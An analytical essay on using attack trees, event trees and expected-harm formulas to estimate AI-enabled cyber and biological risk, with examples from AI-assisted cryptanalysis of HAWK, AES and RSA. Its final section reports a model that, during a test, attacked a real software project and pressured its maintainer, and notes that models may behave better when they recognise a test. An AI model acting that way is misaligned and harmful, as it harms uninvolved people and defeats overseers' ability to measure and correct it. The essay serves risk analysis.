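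SaferAI's model therefore keeps most of the attack tree. It has a root with an AND node, further nodes below it, and values that the analyst combines upwards, but it has no OR node near the top. Schneier's thief has four ways to open the safe, while SaferAI's attacker has one route, with alternatives only inside some of its stages. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out alternative attack paths to keep the model simple. The result seems closer to a shallow attack tree with standard labels than to a different method.

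It also improves on the simplest trees by not requiring the tactics to be independent, because the experts estimate each tactic's chance of success assuming the previous one has worked. This method is valid as long as nobody can complete a tactic without completing all the earlier ones. The calculation uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on each other, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also favours.

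### Nine scenarios

The probability of success is only one of four factors in SaferAI's model:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

AI can therefore raise the harm without changing the tree at all, for example by bringing in people who would never have tried before.

Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. These experts worked on one scenario, in which a criminal group breaks into a small company, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. To estimate each factor, they imagined an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software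 flaws. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

To save effort, they skipped any factor with a baseline probability of at least 85%. This is reasonable for a single step, since making it certain would raise the root probability by at most 18%, but skipping three such steps could miss an increase of up to 63%.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five imaginary specialists. A human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

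With the best AI of October 2025, the models showed a higher total risk than the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. The risk fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for espionage by top state agencies. The simulated experts attributed these decreases to AI tools misleading or slowing down attackers. But Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided range of baseline values with a narrower and more even one, which lowers the average even if AI makes no difference. Some of the decrease may therefore come from the method.

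The researchers could compare the simulated experts with human ones on the small-company scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, as uplift does, so if the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, their product would be 97% too low. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. This suggests that the results for the other scenarios may be too low, although nobody has data to show that the humans were right.

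Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they offer as a starting point for criticism. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not respond to it. The benchmarks have become outdated quickly. The best model in the study solved about 55% of Cybench, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected the test as a measure because the top score had reached about 93%.

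### From probability to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues wanted a common measure for comparing AI companies' safety thresholds, the levels of capability at which a company promises extra precautions. They chose expected harm. For each pathway, meaning a type of attack by a type of attacker, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. They subtract the harm without AI from the harm with it, and add up the differences over all the pathways. P is itself a product of stages, with an OR node for getting in, since an attacker can use either phishing or a software flaw.

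In an example about ransomware against large organisations, attackers make 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Each attempt has a 0.5 chance of success, and each success causes $4 million of damage, so the expected harm is $100 billion a year. AI adds 5,000 attempts, each with a 0.6 chance of success, which increases the expected harm by 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

That calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts, so the result depends heavily on who uses the AI. If the existing gangs used the same AI, each of the 55,000 attempts would have a 0.6 probability of success, the total would be $132 billion, and the increase would be $32 billion.

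The inputs are also illustrative. Anterola and colleagues chose values for ten pathways that add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of the annual harm from cybercrime. They put the extra harm from public access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, at $67.9 billion a year. Nearly three-quarters of this comes from mass attacks by less skilled people, but they say this share reflects how they divided the $500 billion. They don't count any benefit from defenders' use of AI. They are most confident that the extra harm exceeds $1 billion a year, their reference point, whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion.

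One pathway can also lead to another, as when someone steals a password and sells it to a ransomware gang. Anterola and colleagues say that a mature model should represent such connections with an attack tree or a causal graph. They thus suggest that the next version use the structure SaferAI set aside as too detailed.

### Biological misuse

The same formula gives no usable number for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages. The main obstacle at some stages is information, which language models can supply, while at others it is physical work, skill that people learn by doing, or checks by institutions. AI already performs very well on tests of the informational stages, but the evidence that it helps with a complete attack is weak and inconsistent. As in the five-step example, a large improvement at one stage may leave the value at the root low if another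 stage remains very hard.

They give two reasons not to rely on this too much. First, some of the hard stages have several alternative routes, and treating such a stage as a single route makes the whole attack look less likely than it is. If the fourth step in the example had three independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the step's chance would be 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, and the whole attack's would rise from 1.1% to 2.9%. Second, the physical and practical barriers may weaken as AI improves design tools and laboratory automation.

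Analysts of cyberattacks can check their estimates against incident reports and simulated networks. There are almost no modern cases of sophisticated biological attacks, so experts have to estimate what would happen if someone tried one. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the full sequence of stages, still has room to measure improvement, and has support across companies. They therefore set no numerical threshold and describe only what one might look like: a company would take extra precautions if AI multiplied the chance of a complete attack by some agreed amount, such as two, with the improvement coming from the stages that are currently hardest.

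## What does an attack tree miss when the attacker adapts or the AI is highly capable?

### Choices and chances

Experts had to estimate the chances of a biological attack long before language models existed, and in 2008 two groups of American specialists disagreed about how to do it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a set of linked computer models that ranked 28 biological agents by risk, in 2006. The models were built around an event tree, a diagram that starts from a first event and gives each later branch a probability. Engineers had used event trees to study nuclear power plant accidents since the 1970s. The DHS tree also had branches for the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use and which target to attack, and experts gave each choice a probability.

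DHS asked the US National Research Council to review the method. Its committee objected that terrorists choose what they do, unlike storms and reactor failures, which happen at random. It wrote that the probability of a choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It advised against basing any decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

Suppose an attacker has two routes. The first works with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5, and experts expect him to take the first 80% of the time. An event tree puts his chance of success at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. The defender then cuts the first route's chance of success to 0.1. If nobody revises the 80% estimate, the tree gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the defender seems to have removed more than two-thirds of the risk. But an attacker who notices the change will take the second route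 every time and succeed with probability 0.5.

Schneier's trees already allow for this. An OR node takes the value of the attacker's best branch, so it would correctly fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The committee's criticism applies much less to his trees than to trees that fix the attacker's choices in advance.

One of the committee's remedies is close to Schneier's rule. In the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the review, the committee proposed turning the event tree into a decision tree. Wherever the terrorist has a decision to make, the analyst takes the branch with the highest expected damage. Probabilities remain only for things the terrorist doesn't control. Another remedy adds the defender's decisions. The defender picks a defence *d*, the attacker sees it and picks an attack *a*, and the defender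 responds with whatever emergency measures *m* the earlier spending has paid for. The best defence is the one that achieves

min over *d* of max over *a* of min over *m* of damage(*d*, *a*, *m*).

Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) put the committee's case more bluntly in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, arguing that an event tree would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant, because experts would have multiplied a small chance of choosing the World Trade Center by a small chance of choosing planes. That isn't quite fair, since an event tree adds up all its branches, and many small risks can make a large total. The bigger problem is that the tree averages over targets as if the attacker picked among them by chance. If an attack on one target would kill 3,000 people and an attack on any of 99 others would kill 10, a terrorist who chose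 at random would kill about 40 on average, while one who chose the deadliest target would kill 3,000.

### The department's defence

DHS (2008) replied that its experts had already allowed for terrorists being intelligent. Analysts from the intelligence agencies had discussed what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions before giving any probabilities. This reasonably answers the charge that the department treated terrorists like the weather. But it doesn't address the example above, because the estimate of 80% was sensible before the defender acted and wrong afterwards.

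The department's objection to the alternative was stronger. A model in which terrorists always choose the most damaging branch assumes that they know which branch that is. The US government had spent a decade on such predictions and still could not always make them accurately. The analyst needs to know how much damage the terrorists expect, and there is hardly any data on that. Schneier's rule has the same weakness, since it assumes the thief knows which way into the safe is cheapest.

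DHS also commissioned Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt to poll seven specialists in risk analysis. According to DHS, five agreed that event trees were useful for studying terrorism, and the other two wanted to add methods but not replace the trees. The specialists may not have known the 2006 assessment, so the poll supports event trees in general more than that assessment.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt held that experts should estimate the attacker's choices for the current defences, then re-estimate them when the defences change. In the example, the experts would replace 80% with zero and get the right answer. The method can work, but it requires new estimates for every defence being considered, whereas an OR node makes the adjustment automatically.

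### An attacker who does research

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, and his colleague Cox continued the argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They imagined a terrorist who can attempt one of two attacks. Attack A has a 0.3 chance of success and attack B 0.6. Without a defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack, which reduces its deaths to 100,000, or split it between both, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000.

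If the terrorist has only these figures to go on, he will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But he may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work. In that case he will attempt B if it would work (probability 0.6) and A otherwise. The expected deaths are as follows.

| Defence | Terrorist can't test B | Terrorist can test B |
|---|---|---|
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Divided between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

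The better defence depends on what the terrorist can learn, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst case across the possibilities that fit what the defender knows. Here that means dividing the budget, since 144,000 is less than 180,000. If research could only move B's chance to 0.4 or 0.8, and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, B would always be the better attack, and the defender should concentrate the budget on it instead.

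This example reveals a gap in the ordinary OR node. Testing B raises the terrorist's overall chance of success from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, the same as if he could attempt both attacks. An analyst who takes the larger of the two probabilities because the attacker gets only one try will therefore underestimate an attacker who can rehearse. Rehearsal is often possible for a hacker, who can install a copy of the target program, but seldom for a burglar trying to open a safe.

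An attacker may even respond to the analysis itself. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five attacks and always picks the third, because the defender will have prepared for the top two and the bottom two probably won't work. Any ranking the defender produces will then be wrong. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) models the defender as rational but doesn't require the attacker to maximise anything.

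### Branches that people overlook or dismiss

None of these methods helps with an attack that is missing from the tree. Schneier conceded that there is always a chance an analyst will forget one. A highly capable AI makes such an omission more dangerous because it can search for attacks that people have not found.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes such a search. HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which show that a message or website is genuine, and a candidate for a US standard that would withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a secret key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from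 about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. HAWK's larger keys remained impractical to attack, but its users would have needed keys twice as long for the security they had expected. Nobody was using HAWK in real products, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The idea behind the attack was not entirely new, though. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's structure would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they had not established whether anyone could. A careful analyst could have added this attack to the tree as a leaf years earlier, and might well have marked it "impossible".

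The model also tended to dismiss attacks too soon. It ran as several cooperating agents, and the first to consider the symmetry rejected it as infeasible before a second made it work. In a separate project on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, the model at first declined to look for improvements on the grounds that they were impossible. After a few encouraging messages, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on a weakened version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. An analyst who asks a model to check a tree for missing branches should therefore probably ask more than once, and should be suspicious of the answer "impossible".

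The best response to this gap is for defenders to search for new attacks first. HAWK is a good example, since the attack was found before anyone depended on the scheme. In 2008 the National Research Council recommended something similar, in which people would play terrorists, as a fairly cheap way to find what analysts had overlooked. It noted that such exercises reveal weaknesses but do not show which defences to buy. A tree can show which to buy once someone has added the new branch. However, checking a discovery may take longer than making it. The model found its AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it worked.

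### Old leaves with new values

AI also played a part in attacks on RSA, the cipher whose key length PGP's users argued about, though a smaller one than some reports suggested. An attacker can break an RSA key by factoring it, that is, by finding the two large prime numbers whose product it contains. In September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had seemingly not used AI, though Cognition's own AI gave conflicting accounts. However, kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credited AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs).

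AI's contribution to the next record is clearer. On 19 September, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with Claude's help. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing. This made a known attack cheaper without changing the mathematics.

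A 2048-bit key is still far harder to break. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors the records, estimated on 1 December that factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years at Weis's rate. Rumours in late November that AI had broken RSA altogether probably arose from a set of Google papers. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), the papers proved how long the existing method takes but did not contain a faster one.

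The news is worse for 1024-bit keys, the shorter option in the PGP debate. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents had found cheaper ways to attack these keys. Schneier was right that a keystroke recorder was an easier way to read someone's mail than factoring a key of either length. But a spy has to plant the recorder while the victim is using the computer, whereas someone who copied an encrypted message in 1999 can keep it until factoring becomes affordable. Key length therefore matters more than the tree suggested for a message that must stay secret for decades.

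Schneier expected values to change and advised analysts to recalculate. Recalculating protects future messages but not those a spy has already copied, so the analyst has to estimate some leaves' values for a date well in the future. A fixed timetable for recalculating may also be too slow. The White House wanted a new bioterrorism assessment every two years, while the two RSA records came 16 days apart. Analysts would do better to recalculate whenever a new model or result affects a leaf.

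### Leaves that change together

A new model can change many leaves at once. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each works with probability 0.2 if the attacker's AI is weak and 0.8 if it is strong. An analyst who considers both equally likely gives each leaf the average value of 0.5 and multiplies the five to get 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But the chance of completing the attack is 0.2⁵ = 0.03% with the weak AI and 0.8⁵ = 33% with the strong one, which averages about 16%. The analyst's estimate for the root is too low by a factor of about five, even though the estimate for each leaf is correct.

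A Bayesian network, like the one in SaferAI's model, can correct this. In this example, the analyst would add a node for the AI's strength and connect it to all five steps. The network then gives the correct 16%. It can also show the 0.03% and the 33% separately, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to release a stronger model. The plain tree needed five numbers, but the network needs eleven, two for each step and one for the chance that the AI is strong. Experts therefore have more to estimate, and the burden of expert estimates was one of SaferAI's reasons for rejecting full attack trees. The network also leaves out any connection the analyst doesn't think to draw.

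A general improvement in an AI's capability has an especially large effect on long attacks. In the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network, an AI that succeeded at each step with probability 0.9, independently of the others, would finish only 3% of the time. The best model of April 2026 finished in six of ten tries, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.984 per step. Raising the probability of success at each step by less than 0.1 can therefore turn an attack that nearly always fails into one that usually works.

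Some leaves may improve more than others. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. An analyst should probably raise the value for exploitation more confidently than the value for discovery. The simulation also has a route to the goal, since a model has completed it, but a real network may not. The six-in-ten result is therefore good evidence that AI can carry out a long attack, but it is not the chance of breaking into any particular company.

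### Cheap attempts

AI can also make it easy to repeat an attack. An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A tree that records the cost and probability of a single attempt won't show this unless the analyst also asks how many attempts the attacker can make.

It matters whether the attempts are independent. If an attack works on 1% of companies because only 1% have a certain flaw, then 300 attempts on one company are no better than one, but one attempt on each of 300 companies will probably succeed somewhere. Being able to make many attempts with little effort therefore helps criminals who don't mind whom they rob more than it helps a spy who wants one particular secret.

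Defenders also learn from failed attempts. The National Research Council's committee criticised the 2006 assessment for modelling a series of attacks as if nothing changed between them, since every assumption would need revising after the first attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can keep trying is almost certain to succeed eventually. But if each failure also gives the defender a 5% chance of noticing him and shutting him out for good, his chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17%. A defence can therefore prevent most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed without changing the value of any leaf, provided that the attacker can't easily return in disguise.

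### No malicious goal at the root

An attack tree starts from what an attacker wants, but an AI system may carry out an attack when nobody wants one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. While working on its task, the model attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model attacked no less often when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

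SaferAI's formula for annual harm starts with the number of attackers. If the analyst counts only people with bad intentions, this case has none, so the formula gives zero. The attack belongs further down the tree, as one way of completing a task that may itself be harmless. Putting a loss at the root instead of a goal, as MATRA does for accidents, would at least give the analyst somewhere to record the attack.

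In such a case, though, the arithmetic for accidents applies only to how often an agent resorts to an attack, which can be treated as a frequency, like the booking agent's faulty command. If it happened in one task out of 10,000, a company that ran a million tasks could expect about 100 attacks. But once the agent has begun, it can look for a route that works and switch when one fails, so the rules for an intelligent adversary apply to the nodes below the decision to attack.

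The frequency is also hard to measure. Researchers can't rely on asking the model, because the model in the institute's test often called such attacks harmful when asked about them separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate will be lower than the rate in ordinary use.
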